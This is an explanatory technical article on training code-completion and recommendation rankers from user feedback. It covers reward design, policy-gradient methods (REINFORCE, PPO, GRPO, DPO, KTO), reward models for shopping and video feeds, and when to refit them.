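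Yahoo's dataset has about 23 documents per query and Microsoft's has more than 120. Xu and colleagues suggest that the larger number of choices made learning harder, though the Yahoo data also had three times as many queries and perhaps better features. The list rewards were nDCG scores calculated from expert labels. Real users provide a much rougher signal, such as whether they search again, so learning from them is probably harder than it was in the experiment.

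### Waiting to see what the user keeps

A system can also delay the reward until the developer has had time to keep or change the code. Sweep, which makes an open autocomplete model, records a developer's edits for about 30 seconds after each suggestion. It rewards completions that match what the developer kept and penalises those they rewrote. Sweep introduced this because its model, trained on another language model's rankings, added defensive checks that nobody had asked for. The change raised the acceptance rate by about 2% beyond what other training had achieved.

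Comparing a rejected suggestion with the developer's later code can also provide information about the suggestion. Suppose the developer types past completion B without reading it, then writes the same check for an empty list. An accept/reject reward penalises B, whereas a reward for matching the final code gives it credit. The matching reward would still penalise B if the developer wrote something different that worked equally well.

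Academic research on code completion often uses finished code in a similar way, because the researchers have no live users. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) describes rewards based on how closely a completion matches the code in an existing project, or on how much the retrieved context helps a model predict that code. The existing code has usually survived much longer than 30 seconds, but it doesn't show whether the developer would have welcomed a suggestion while writing it.

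The longer a system waits before recording the developer's later code, the harder that code is to interpret. *How We Built Zeta2* (Kunkle, 2026) describes how the code editor Zed takes a snapshot of the code once the developer has left the area alone for ten seconds. By then, the developer may have changed their mind or a coding agent may have rewritten everything, so a sensible suggestion will look wrong. Zed proposes running its model about 50 times on the original code. If no prediction comes close to the final version, the team treats the example as noise. Even then, it generally trains on the closest prediction instead of the final code. Zed is also testing a "kept rate", the share of predicted characters that remain in the snapshot, to compare models.

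Waiting an hour before scoring a suggestion would catch more cases where developers accept code to inspect it and then delete it. It would also favor code that nobody has a reason to touch. Boilerplate in a file that the developer has closed would get a perfect score, as would a bug that they haven't noticed yet. A line that prints a variable during debugging would score zero if the developer deleted it after finding the problem, even though it was useful.

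A long delay before the reward also slows training. Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours for each step when it can read the reward almost immediately. Waiting an hour for every outcome would lengthen each step to 2.5 to 3 hours, so the model would get about a third fewer updates a day.

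## Updating the ranker with policy gradients

After setting the reward, engineers need a rule that turns each accept or reject into a change in the ranker's scores. Nobody has a formula for the user's decision, so training can't work backwards through it as it does through a neural network. Policy gradients avoid this problem by adjusting how often the ranker makes each choice.

### From scores to probabilities

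When the system shows one candidate, the policy is the softmax of the candidates' scores. In the running example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 for completions A, B and C become probabilities π(A) = 0.665, π(B) = 0.245 and π(C) = 0.090. Engineers can add "show nothing" as a fourth candidate with its own score, so that the policy can withhold suggestions. The examples below omit this option unless it matters.

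For an ordered list, repeating the softmax draw among the remaining candidates gives the Plackett–Luce model. The probability of a ranking y is the product of the draws, where s is a candidate's score:

$$\pi(y)=\prod_{k}\frac{e^{s_{y_k}}}{\sum_{j\ \text{not yet placed}}e^{s_j}}$$

The order B, A, C has a probability of 0.245 × 0.881 × 1 = 0.216, because A has an 88.1% chance of beating C once B is placed first. The most likely order is A, B, C, at 0.486. Oosterhuis, Jagerman and colleagues (2026), in *Exposure-Based Reinforcement Learning to Rank*, point out that sampling such a ranking takes little computation, because the system only has to add random noise from the Gumbel distribution to each score and sort the results.

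### The REINFORCE update

Let R(a) be the average reward when the system shows candidate a. The policy's expected reward is J = Σ π(a)R(a), and its gradient with respect to the ranker's weights is

$$\nabla J=\sum_a R(a)\,\nabla\pi(a)=\sum_a \pi(a)\,R(a)\,\nabla\log\pi(a)=\mathbb{E}\left[R\,\nabla\log\pi(a)\right]$$

The middle step uses the identity ∇log π = ∇π / π. R(a) has no gradient because the weights affect how often a developer sees B, but not how the developer reacts to it. Lambert shows that every term describing the environment's response also drops out of the gradient for a sequence of actions.

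The final expression is an average over the policy's own choices, so a single shown candidate and the user's reaction provide an unbiased estimate of it. This is the REINFORCE algorithm. For softmax, the derivative of log π(a) with respect to score j is 1 − π(j) if j is the candidate shown and −π(j) otherwise. With the rewards from the previous section, two possible events give these score gradients:

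| Event | Reward | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system shows B and the developer accepts | 0.75 | −0.50 | +0.57 | −0.07 |
| The system shows A and the developer rejects | −0.25 | −0.08 | +0.06 | +0.02 |

Adding a tenth of the first row to the scores raises B's probability from 24.5% to 26.4%. Accepting B lowers A's score even though the developer never saw A. Rejecting A raises B's score more than C's only because B already had a higher probability.

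A single update can point the wrong way. Suppose the chances of acceptance are 0.40, 0.30 and 0.10, as before. The gradient averaged over many requests is (+0.034, −0.012, −0.022), which favors A. The update from accepting B pushes in the opposite direction and is more than ten times as large. Training works only because such errors cancel out over many requests, and *Low-variance estimation in the Plackett-Luce model via quasi-Monte Carlo sampling* (2022) notes that the variance of these updates can make training slow.

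In *Introducing Deep Reinforcement Learning to NLU Ranking Tasks*, Yu, Su and Barut used REINFORCE to train a ranker for a voice assistant. Separate models for music, shopping and other domains proposed interpretations of a request, and the ranker picked one. The reward was −1 if the user showed dissatisfaction, for example by stopping a song as soon as it started, and +1 otherwise. In simulations on logged requests, the best ranker made 3.9% fewer errors than the baseline when it learned only from requests without signs of dissatisfaction, and 4.4% fewer when it learned from both kinds.

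This is weak evidence that negative feedback helps. Two other policy-gradient rankers improved slightly less on the same measure with negative feedback than without it, and the two experiments also differed in how training began. The tests also counted the production system's response as correct whenever the user hadn't shown dissatisfaction, so a ranker could score well by reproducing errors that users had tolerated.

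### Baselines

The standard way to reduce the noise is to subtract a baseline b from the reward. The difference, R − b, is the advantage, which measures how much better the outcome was than expected. The baseline doesn't change the average update, because the probabilities always sum to 1:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[b\,\nabla\log\pi(a)\right]=b\sum_a\nabla\pi(a)=b\,\nabla 1=0$$

Suppose the reward is 1 for an accept and 0 for a reject. The average reward in the example is about 0.35, and subtracting it from each reward reduces the average squared length of the score gradient by about a quarter.

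The rewards 0.75 and −0.25 are 1 and 0 minus a baseline of 0.25, so the 25% threshold has no effect on the average update if the policy must always show something. The threshold matters only when the policy is allowed to show nothing, because that option's reward stays at zero.

A better baseline varies with the request. An accept is less informative if the developer has just written a comment asking for exactly this code than if they are typing quickly with their own plan in mind. The baseline can use any information available before the system picks a candidate, but it can't depend on the choice itself. Copilot's first-stage filter meets this condition because it predicts acceptance from the code and recent activity alone.

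### Assigning credit within a list

A list adds another source of noise. Suppose the menu shows B, A, C and the developer accepts B. If training treats the whole ranking as one action with a reward of 1, the score gradient is the sum of the gradients for each draw:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing B first | −0.67 | +0.76 | −0.09 |
| Placing A above C | +0.12 | 0 | −0.12 |
| Whole ranking | −0.55 | +0.76 | −0.21 |

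The accept also rewarded the ranker for placing A above C, about which the developer expressed no opinion. Oosterhuis and colleagues describe an alternative that credits each document's reward only to the placements up to and including its own. In the example, this leaves only the first row.

They also reduce the noise by calculating the expected reward for the first position exactly, summing over every candidate that could appear there instead of sampling one. Their methods converged faster and produced better rankings than earlier algorithms for the Plackett–Luce model. But the exact calculation needs a relevance value for every candidate, which labels provide. A user who sees only B gives no such value for A or C.

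### Limiting each update

Collecting feedback is slow, so engineers want to take several training steps on each batch. After the first step, the policy no longer matches the one that collected the data. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) compares the two through the ratio ρ = π(a)/π_old(a), the candidate's current probability divided by its probability when the system showed it. PPO maximizes

$$\min\left(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\right)$$

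where A is the advantage and "clip" keeps the ratio within the given range. With ε = 0.2, an accept of B pushes its probability up from 0.245, but the push stops once the probability passes 0.294. A reject of A stops having an effect once A's probability falls from 0.665 to below 0.532. If updates from other requests have instead raised A's probability to 0.85, the reject still pushes it down at full strength.

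Clipping doesn't affect the first step on a batch, when ρ is 1. Lambert reports that engineers usually take one to four steps before collecting a new batch. Over many batches the policy can still drift a long way, which is why RLHF adds the KL penalty. The policy that best balances reward against the penalty has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(a)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)\,e^{R(a)/\beta}$$

Here β is the weight of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. In the example, the expected rewards are 0.15, 0.05 and −0.15. If the original ranker is the reference, the best policies are:

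| Penalty weight β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The penalty also preserves some variety. With β = 0.1, developers still see B on about 12% of requests, so the system would detect a shift in their preference toward B.

Calculating the exact penalty for a ranked list means covering every possible order, and ten candidates can be ordered in about 3.6 million ways. *On-Policy Distillation Meets Off-Policy GRPO* (Prabhakar, Pan and Ankisettipalli, 2026) avoids this when training its small reranker by calculating the penalty only for the first item placed.

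### Why GRPO doesn't suit live feedback

PPO usually trains a second neural network to predict the reward and uses it as the baseline. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), now common in training language models, replaces that network with a group of outputs for the same request. The advantage of output i is

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{standard deviation}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

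Suppose the policy draws four completions and the developer would accept only one. The rewards are 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.43, so the accepted completion has an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others has −0.58.

In a live editor, however, the developer sees one completion and the system receives one reward. The mean of a single reward is the reward itself, so the numerator is zero and the ranker learns nothing. Showing the other completions one after another wouldn't fix this, because by the second suggestion the developer has read the first and may have changed the code, so the rewards no longer apply to the same request. Showing them all side by side would interrupt the developer much more and measure a choice among four rather than the value of each one shown alone.

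Even from a complete group, the policy gets no learning signal if every output earns the same reward, because all the advantages are zero (*RePO*, 2025). If each completion has an independent 30% chance of acceptance, developers would reject all four in a group about 24% of the time.

Xu and Ding (2025), in *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, return to one output per request. Their method keeps a running estimate of the success rate for each prompt and uses it as the baseline:

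$$\hat v_{\text{new}}=\hat v_{\text{old}}+\eta\,(R-\hat v_{\text{old}})$$

The step size η grows when the policy has changed a lot since it last answered that prompt, so old results lose weight faster. The method then rescales the advantages across the whole batch rather than within each group. On five sets of hard math problems, it scored 3.4 percentage points higher than GRPO on average.

The math problems came from a fixed collection, so the same prompts recurred. Popular search queries also recur, and a search engine could keep such an estimate for each one. A code editor almost never receives the same unfinished file twice, so it would need a model that predicts the baseline from features of the request. Alternatively, engineers can keep GRPO and score the whole group with a learned model of the user, as the next section describes.

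### What recent rerankers use as the reward

Recent rerankers can use groups and other comparisons because their reward sources can score as many rankings as training requires. *REARANK* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to reason about 20 passages and then output a ranking. The model generated 32 answers for each input, and human relevance labels for only 179 queries were enough to score them all. Pairing each query with many random sets of passages turned those labels into about 12,000 training examples. Training raised the model's nDCG@10 by 4.5 points on a collection of search tasks unlike its training data.

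Most of REARANK's reward measures how far the new order closes the gap to a perfect one:

$$\frac{\text{nDCG}_{\text{new}}-\text{nDCG}_{\text{initial}}}{\text{nDCG}_{\text{best}}-\text{nDCG}_{\text{initial}}}$$

The remaining 20% of the reward is for writing the answer in the correct format. A live system couldn't calculate the reward from a user's reaction to one order, because it wouldn't know how the user would have reacted to the initial order or the best one.

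RRPO, which Wu and colleagues developed for question answering, has a similar dependence. It adds passages one at a time and, after each addition, scores a language model's answer against the known correct one. The baseline is the score the language model gets when the original reranker greedily picks the same number of passages. The researchers also tried training a network to predict the baseline, as in ordinary PPO, but found it ineffective because the rewards were so discrete. With users, the greedy baseline would require showing the same person both the new selection and the original reranker's.

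The reported gains from RRPO are modest. Training raised the share of exactly correct answers by 0.1 to 1.4 percentage points for three of the rerankers tested.

*ERANK* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO to train a model that scores each document separately, from 0 to 10. The model first learned from scores written by a larger model. During reinforcement learning, it scored each of a query's 20 documents five times, and the researchers sorted all 100 scores together. A document labelled relevant received a reward of 1 divided by its rank, while an irrelevant one ranked above any relevant document received a penalty.

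This reward raised the average result on four benchmarks from 32.8 to 33.8, while a reward for matching the larger model's score on each document lowered it to 31.1. A user who accepts or rejects a single code suggestion is also judging one item, without the comparison to the rest of the list that ERANK's successful reward provided.

User feedback is also much noisier than these rewards. Labels give the same order the same score every time, whereas developers in the running example accept A 40% of the time and B 30% of the time. The system would need to show each about 180 times for the difference in acceptance rates to be twice its standard error. Learning from live feedback also means showing developers the poor choices that the ranker explores, while exploring them with labels only takes computation.

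Even so, there is evidence that scoring the ranker's own attempts is useful. Prabhakar and colleagues trained a small reranker by sampling eight rankings per query and scoring them against a larger model's relevance judgements. On 11 unfamiliar search tasks, it scored 4.6 points higher in nDCG@6 than a version trained only to imitate the larger model's scores. On the full set of 126 tasks, its lead was 2.4 points. The two versions were nearly tied on data similar to the training data.

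### DPO: learning from pairs

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips both the reward model and the reinforcement-learning loop. It starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty and solves it for the reward:

$$R(a)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}+\beta\log Z$$

Substituting this into the Bradley–Terry model gives a loss that depends only on the policy. Z cancels because both candidates belong to the same request. If the user chose c over r, the loss is

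$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(c)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(c)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(r)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(r)}\right)$$

For a softmax reranker, the denominators cancel too, leaving

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[(s_c-s_r)-(s_c^{\mathrm{ref}}-s_r^{\mathrm{ref}})\right]\right)$$

This is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, except that it uses the change in the score gap relative to the reference ranker. DPO is attractive for language models mainly because it avoids generating and scoring new answers during training. This matters less for a reranker, which can directly calculate the probabilities of all the candidates in its short list.

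The choice of β can change which suggestion ranks first. Suppose 60% of developers prefer B to A, while the reference ranker scores A one point higher. With enough data, the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss puts B ahead by 0.41 points. DPO with β = 1 leaves A ahead by 0.59 points, while β = 0.1 puts B ahead by 3.05 points, so the policy shows B about 21 times as often as A.

*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu et al., 2024) proves that DPO can favor the minority's choice in this way and presents this as a weakness. But even with β = 1, DPO moves the policy toward B, and A stays ahead only because the penalty is strong. The result with β = 0.1 could be as much of a problem, since it turns a mild majority preference into near-certainty.

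Another weakness Lambert describes is that DPO only widens the gap between the chosen and rejected answers, so both can become less likely while answers that nobody judged become more likely. This happens on a small scale in the example, where raising B's score and lowering A's by half a point each increases C's probability from 9% to 10%.

DPO suits feedback such as Copilot Arena's, where developers choose between two completions for the same code, but not a log of single suggestions. Pairing an accepted suggestion from one request with a rejected one from another would bring back the unknown Z terms. The comparison could also mislead, because a mediocre suggestion can be accepted when the request is easy.

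### KTO: learning from unpaired accepts and rejects

KTO, short for Kahneman–Tversky optimization, needs only a record of whether each output was desirable. Its name comes from the psychologists who found that people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. For each record, KTO calculates r = log(π(a)/π_ref(a)), which measures how much more likely the policy has become to choose that candidate. The loss is

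$$\begin{aligned}
\text{accept:}&\quad \lambda_D\left[1-\sigma(\beta(r-z_0))\right]\\
\text{reject:}&\quad \lambda_U\left[1-\sigma(\beta(z_0-r))\right]
\end{aligned}$$

The reference point z₀ is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model, and it is held constant within each training step. Language models have too many possible outputs for it to be calculated exactly, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it by pairing prompts with answers to other prompts. A softmax reranker can calculate it directly from its list of candidates.

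The weights λ_D and λ_U act much like the rewards for accepts and rejects. At the start of training, r and z₀ are both zero and the slope of σ is 0.25. With λ_D = 3 and λ_U = 1, KTO's first step on an accept or reject is therefore β times the REINFORCE step with rewards of 0.75 and −0.25. If the reference model also collected the log, this step favors suggestions with more than a 25% chance of acceptance.

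Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing the weights so that λ_D times the number of accepts is between 1 and 1.5 times λ_U times the number of rejects. If developers accept 30% of suggestions and λ_U is 1, λ_D should be between 2.3 and 3.5, which implies a threshold between 22% and 30%. The recommendation comes from experiments on language-model benchmarks and doesn't account for the cost of interrupting a developer. For a code editor, deriving the weights from the desired threshold makes more sense.

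As training continues, KTO gives less weight to records that the policy strongly contradicts or already fits well. This can protect the policy from mislabelled feedback, such as a reject from a developer who never read the suggestion, though it can also make KTO ignore difficult but correct examples. A reranker may get little protection. If B's probability falls from 0.245 to 0.01, r is only −3.2. With the usual β of 0.1, an accept of B still has at least 90% of its original weight. The effect is stronger for language models because the probabilities of long texts can change by much larger factors.

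The experiments support learning from unpaired feedback, though none involved training a reranker. Ethayarajh and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on data from a public collection of chatbot conversations and had GPT-4 compare its answers with reference answers. The model won 60% of comparisons after DPO and 65% after KTO. It won 63% after KTO with only one answer per prompt, which used 72% less data. The margins of error were about 3.6 percentage points, so the 63% result is best read as a tie with DPO. In another test, KTO still outperformed DPO after the researchers discarded 90% of the desirable examples and increased the weight of the rest.

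A log of single code suggestions therefore fits KTO better than DPO. But if the model only reorders candidates, an ordinary classifier can learn from the same records, and it also predicts a probability of acceptance that engineers can compare with any threshold. KTO has a clearer advantage when the model also writes the suggestions, because its loss limits how much training changes what the model writes. Neither KTO nor DPO corrects for suggestions that developers never noticed.

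## Training the ranker against a model of the user

GRPO and similar methods need scores for several rankings of the same request, but users react to only one. Many shopping and video apps therefore train a reward model on past reactions and use it in place of the user. This also keeps customers from seeing the bad rankings produced during training.

If the system shows only one candidate, best-of-n makes reinforcement learning unnecessary. A whole list has too many possible orders to score them all for every request. Training does most of that search in advance, so the ranker can produce a good list directly.

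### The evaluator–generator scheme

Papers on recommendation call the reward model an evaluator and the ranker a generator. Training usually has three steps:

1. Fit the reward model to logged lists and to what users clicked or bought from each list.
2. Freeze the reward model, so that its weights no longer change.
3. Let the ranker propose lists for logged requests, score them with the reward model, and make high-scoring lists more probable.

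The reward model takes a whole list as input because people's reaction to one item can depend on the others. *AliExpress Learning-To-Rank* (Huzhang, Pang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of the decoy effect, in which an item sells better beside a similar but more expensive one.

Suppose a shop sells a large jar of coffee, a mug, and a small jar that costs more than the large one. Hardly anyone buys the small jar, but seeing it first makes the large jar look like a bargain. These invented figures show each item's chance of being bought:

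| Order | Large jar | Mug | Small jar | Expected purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large jar, mug, small jar | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| Small jar, large jar, mug | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.48 |

A ranker that sorts items by each item's own chance of being bought puts the small jar last. Measures such as nDCG, calculated from purchases made under the old order, also give a higher score when the jar is last.

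### EG-Rerank at AliExpress

Huzhang's team built EG-Rerank for AliExpress, Alibaba's international shopping site. It treats ranking as a series of decisions. The state is the customer and the items placed so far, the action is the next item, and the reward is the predicted chance that the customer buys that item. The rewards add up to the expected number of purchases:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{purchases}\mid \text{list},u]=\sum_{i=1}^{N}P(\text{buy item } i\mid \text{items }1,\dots,i,\;u)$$

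Here u is the customer. Placing the small jar first earns only 0.01 immediately, but the next two items earn 0.47. Placing the large jar first earns 0.20, and the rest of the list earns 0.16. The formula assumes that people read from top to bottom, so a decoy can help only the items below it.

EG-Rerank trains the ranker with PPO. The ranker finishes the list several times from the same point, and the average of the predicted purchases serves as the baseline, replacing the network that usually predicts it. Dividing the advantage by the standard deviation makes this much like GRPO applied to partly finished lists. This approach is possible only because the reward model can score every completion.

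Purchases are rare, so the reward model also learned to predict clicks. In tests on logged data, it scored the logged list higher than the same items in reversed or random order almost 100% of the time. Given one list with a purchase and one without, it identified the list with the purchase 87% of the time. The reversed and random tests are easier than they look, since a model could pass them just by recognising how the production ranker tends to order items.

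Lists unlike the logged ones are a greater risk, because the reward model was not trained on customers' reactions to them. The researchers demonstrated this with an artificial task of ordering 30 items by a known rule. A model trained on a biased sample of orderings made larger errors on random orderings than on new ones from the same biased source.

EG-Rerank+ therefore adds a discriminator, a model that learns to distinguish logged lists from the ranker's own. Its score is part of the reward, so the ranker gets less reward for lists that look unlike the logged ones. The KL penalty has a similar purpose, but the discriminator scores the lists themselves. Both also discourage unfamiliar lists that customers would have liked.

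### How well the predictions matched sales

Huzhang and colleagues first tested the method with simulated customers, which let them compare predictions with the true expected number of purchases. RankNet* is the version of an older pairwise ranker that AliExpress was using.

| Method | nDCG | Predicted purchases per list | True purchases per list |
|---|---|---|---|
| RankNet* | 0.97 | 5.59 | 5.54 |
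| Ordinary PPO | 0.76 | 7.10 | 6.78 |
| EG-Rerank | 0.70 | 7.36 | 6.96 |
| EG-Rerank+ | 0.69 | 7.37 | 6.97 |

The researchers then compared every pair of methods in the experiment. nDCG was wrong about which method was better for 73% of the pairs, while the reward model was wrong for only 10%. The simulation somewhat exaggerates nDCG's weakness, because its customers disliked seeing similar items together and nDCG doesn't account for such effects.

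The table also shows that the reward model overestimated purchases per list by 0.05 for RankNet* but by 0.40 for EG-Rerank, as one would expect if training favors lists that the model overrates. The discriminator barely changed this, possibly because the simulated training lists were random and so covered many kinds of list.

The usual offline measure, the AUC within each list that led to a purchase, was just as misleading about results on the live site. It was calculated from purchases made under the old order. RankNet* scored 0.783 and EG-Rerank scored 0.512, barely better than a random order, but EG-Rerank had the higher conversion rate (purchases divided by visiting customers) on 13 of 14 days.

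Calculating the measure from purchases under the new order didn't solve the problem. On each of four days, one strategy scored about 0.80, higher than two alternatives, but its conversion rate was 7% to 10% lower than the baseline's. The researchers explain that a ranker can score well by showing one attractive item followed by irrelevant ones, since it correctly predicts that nobody will buy the rest.

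A separate reward model predicted the results of three A/B tests before they began:

| Comparison | Predicted change | Actual change in conversion |
|---|---|---|
| RankNet* against no reranking | +15.2% | +5.96% |
| EG-Rerank against RankNet* | +9.94% | +2.22% |
| EG-Rerank+ against EG-Rerank | +0.81% | +0.63% |

The reward model scored the better system higher each time, but its first two predictions were about 2.5 and 4.5 times too large. An exact match was unlikely because its score doesn't measure quite the same thing as the conversion rate. On this evidence, engineers could use a reward model to decide which ranker to test, but not to forecast how much it will help. The discriminator's gain of 0.63% is also uncertain, because the standard deviation during the test was 0.8 percentage points.

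### Crediting an item for its effect on the others

*GRN* (Feng, Hu and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar system for the Chinese shopping app Taobao. Its reward model reads the list in both directions, so an item can also affect the predictions for those above it. Each item's reward is the difference it makes to the list's predicted total. Without the small jar, the expected purchases fall from 0.48 to 0.35, so its reward is 0.13 even though its own chance of purchase is 0.01.

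Sorting items by the reward model's predictions gave a lower predicted total for the top five items than the trained ranker did (0.184 against 0.203). Each prediction applies to an item at a particular place in a particular list, and sorting changes that place. In a week of live testing in September 2020, GRN raised the number of items people browsed by 5.2% and the number they clicked by 6.1%, compared with Taobao's existing reranker.

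### Whole-page policy improvement

A more recent method from Meta gives each position on the page its own training target. Qiu, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generative Ranking Policies for Whole-Page Optimization*, point out that some earlier methods give every choice on a page the same signal, while others imitate good lists found before training, which stay largely fixed as the ranker improves. Their method repeats four steps:

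1. The current ranker, π_k, generates pages for a batch of requests. Each page provides a series of partial pages, from empty to almost full.
2. For each partial page s, the method tries several alternatives for the next item a. The current ranker completes the page after each one, and the reward model scores the complete page. The expected score is Q(s, a).
3. The method shifts probability toward the items that led to better pages.
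4. The ranker trains to match these new probabilities, then becomes the current ranker for the next round.

The formula for the third step is

$$q_k(a\mid s)=\frac{\pi_k(a\mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}}{\sum_b \pi_k(b\mid s)\,e^{Q(s,b)/\tau}}$$

where τ controls the size of the change. Suppose the ranker starts the page with the large jar 60% of the time, the mug 30% and the small jar 10%, and the resulting pages have average scores of 0.36, 0.37 and 0.48. With τ = 0.05, the new probabilities are 29%, 18% and 53%. With τ = 1, the small jar rises only to 11%.

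This is the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, except that the reference is the current ranker instead of a fixed model, so the changes accumulate. If the page scores stayed the same, a second round with τ = 0.05 would raise the small jar from 53% to 92%.

Qiu and colleagues prove that an exact update never lowers the average page score J:

$$J(q_k)-J(\pi_k)=\tau\sum_{t=1}^{L}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim q_k}\left[\mathrm{KL}_s(q_k\|\pi_k)+\mathrm{KL}_s(\pi_k\|q_k)\right]\ge 0$$

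The sum runs over the L positions on the page, and the average is over the partial pages that the updated ranker produces. Neither KL term can be negative, so the score rises whenever the probabilities change. Repeated exact updates converge to the highest-scoring page if the initial ranker gives every allowed choice a nonzero probability. After K rounds, the remaining gap to the highest score is at most a constant divided by K.

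The proof requires exact values of Q and a ranker that matches its targets exactly, but the practical method only approximates both. It uses a single sampled completion for each alternative, and on the public datasets it tries at most eight alternatives per position. Trying fewer alternatives doesn't by itself invalidate the guarantee, because the method leaves the probabilities of untried items unchanged.

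The guarantee also applies only to the reward model's score. If the reward model gives its highest score to a page that users would hate, exact updates will converge to that page.

The researchers tested the method on logs from a short-video app (KuaiRand-1K), purchase logs (RL4RS) and logs from a large content feed. They also used a synthetic benchmark with a known best page.

| Dataset | Measure | Best competing method | Whole-page policy improvement |
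|---|---|---|---|
| KuaiRand-1K | Gain over logged pages | 32.75% (PPO) | 34.35% |
| RL4RS | Gain over logged pages | 6.43% (GRPO) | 7.09% |
| Content feed | Gain over logged pages | 12.75% (DeGRe, which imitates lists found by search) | 13.92% |
| Synthetic | Share of the best possible score | 94.64% (PPO) | 97.16% |

No users saw the new pages. In the first three rows, a second learned model, which the rankers couldn't query during training, judged the results. This is a fairer test than the training reward, but two models trained on similar logs can make the same mistakes. Qiu's team says that the gains are not estimates of online benefits. On KuaiRand-1K, the ranker could also bring in videos that the user saw over the next 24 hours, while on RL4RS it could only reorder the existing items. This may partly explain why the gains on KuaiRand-1K were so much larger.

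In the synthetic test, every method trained on the true scores, which avoided the problem of an inaccurate judge. Each request had ten candidates, so the researchers could score all 3.6 million orders to find the best one. Simulated users grew tired of repeated topics and formats but responded well to complementary ones. Whole-page policy improvement and PPO earned nearly the same share of the best possible score from the items' individual appeal (75.0% and 75.2%), but whole-page policy improvement earned more from how the items worked together (22.2% against 19.5%). This result shows that the method searches well, but it doesn't show whether the method can cope with a faulty reward model.

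The method needs many queries to the reward model during training. On the content feed, it made 396 million, or about 2,000 for each logged page in the training set, while GRPO made 14 million. The extra queries might explain part of the method's lead, but GRPO's choices became almost deterministic early in training, so more queries might not have helped it. After training, the ranker produces each page without querying the reward model.

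*Reasoning While Recommending* (Zhang, January 2026) uses the older scheme but gives the ranker extra computation for difficult choices. Zhang observes that rankers are most uncertain in the middle of a list. When the probabilities are spread across many candidates, the ranker combines information about the remaining items and reconsiders before choosing. On KuaiRand data, allowing one such step per item raised the reward model's score by 1.1% and nDCG@10 from 0.744 to 0.753, but ranking took 44% longer. The reward model's score was also the training reward, so the 1.1% gain shows only that the ranker became better at earning that reward. Zhang did not run a live test.

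### What the reward model leaves out

A frozen reward model can represent only the kinds of feedback its designers chose. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) compares two rewards in live tests of a complete video recommender at Kuaishou, a Chinese video company. One came from a reward model that combined several objectives, and the other directly from users, mainly from how long they watched. On one of the company's apps, the reward model raised likes by 7.8% and time in the app by 0.16% over the previous recommender, while direct feedback raised them by 4.0% and 0.21%. The report attributes the difference to what each reward measured, so the comparison doesn't show that real feedback is better in general.

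A single score can also hide why a list did badly. Yan and Li (2026), in *ReAlign*, therefore separate exposure from value, much as the position-based model does, and add up the results over the list:

$$\text{reward}=\sum_{t=1}^{n}P(\text{user reaches position }t)\times\text{value of item }t$$

If a fifth of the remaining users leave after each item, 64% reach the third position, so an item there counts for 64% of its value. The reward model also predicts separate values for outcomes such as clicks and watch time, and the company sets the weight of each. The evidence for this design comes only from offline experiments.

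Some developers have stopped using separate reward models. *OneSearch-V2* (2026) argues that such models overfit to a narrow part of the historical logs, and rewards its search system directly from user behavior instead. *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which the reward from a pretrained scorer rose during training while recommendation accuracy fell.

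### When to refit it

Reward models become outdated partly because users and products change. AliExpress trained its models on the latest two weeks of logs, which contained about 100 million lists and a million purchases. *Long-History User Transformers for Real-Time Ad Ranking* (2026) reports that using a six-month-old version of a user model reduced its gain by 3.4 points. That model ranked ads and wasn't a reward model, but both kinds of model predict behavior from past logs.

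Behavior can also change within a day. In *Dual-Rerank*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that click rates in Kuaishou's video search differ between busy and quiet hours. Their system corrects a pretrained reward model with users' latest clicks and long views, and updates the ranker continuously. It also rescales rewards within each batch so that a quiet hour doesn't look like a series of bad rankings. In a month-long test on 5% of traffic, the share of long views rose by 0.4% according to the paper's text, or 1.1% according to its table.

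Even if users never changed, training the ranker would make the reward model less reliable. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of RLHF for language models, explains that the reward model learns from the original model's outputs, which mostly earn low rewards. As training produces outputs with higher predicted rewards, those predictions can stop matching people's preferences. The usual remedy is to collect feedback on the new outputs, refit the reward model and train again, which is slow and expensive.

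Refitting has diminishing returns. In simulations with language models, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that each round reduced overoptimisation but never eliminated it, and that the gains began to level off after three rounds. The simulated preferences stayed fixed, so a live ranker would still need later refits as its users and products changed.

A fixed schedule alone is therefore a poor way to decide when to refit the reward model. A more direct check is to compare predicted and actual acceptance on lists that the new ranker has shown to users. Checking only old logged lists could miss errors on the new ranker's lists. In the AliExpress simulation, the reward model's error was 0.05 purchases per list for RankNet*, but eight times as large for the ranker trained against it.

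## Training on live traffic and limiting the risk

A ranker that learns directly from users needs fresh feedback, just as a reward model does. Every update changes what the system shows, so the existing log contains reactions to the previous ranker's results. Engineers can release each update quickly and train on the new reactions, or keep using the old log and correct for the difference between the two rankers.

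### Why old feedback goes stale

Suppose developers would accept completion A 30% of the time, B 40% and C 10%, but the ranker shows A on 66.5% of requests, B on 24.5% and C on 9%. Over 1,000 requests, the log would contain about 200 accepts of A, 98 of B and 9 of C. With a reward of 1 for an accept and 0 for a reject, the first REINFORCE step correctly makes B more probable, since B has the highest acceptance rate.

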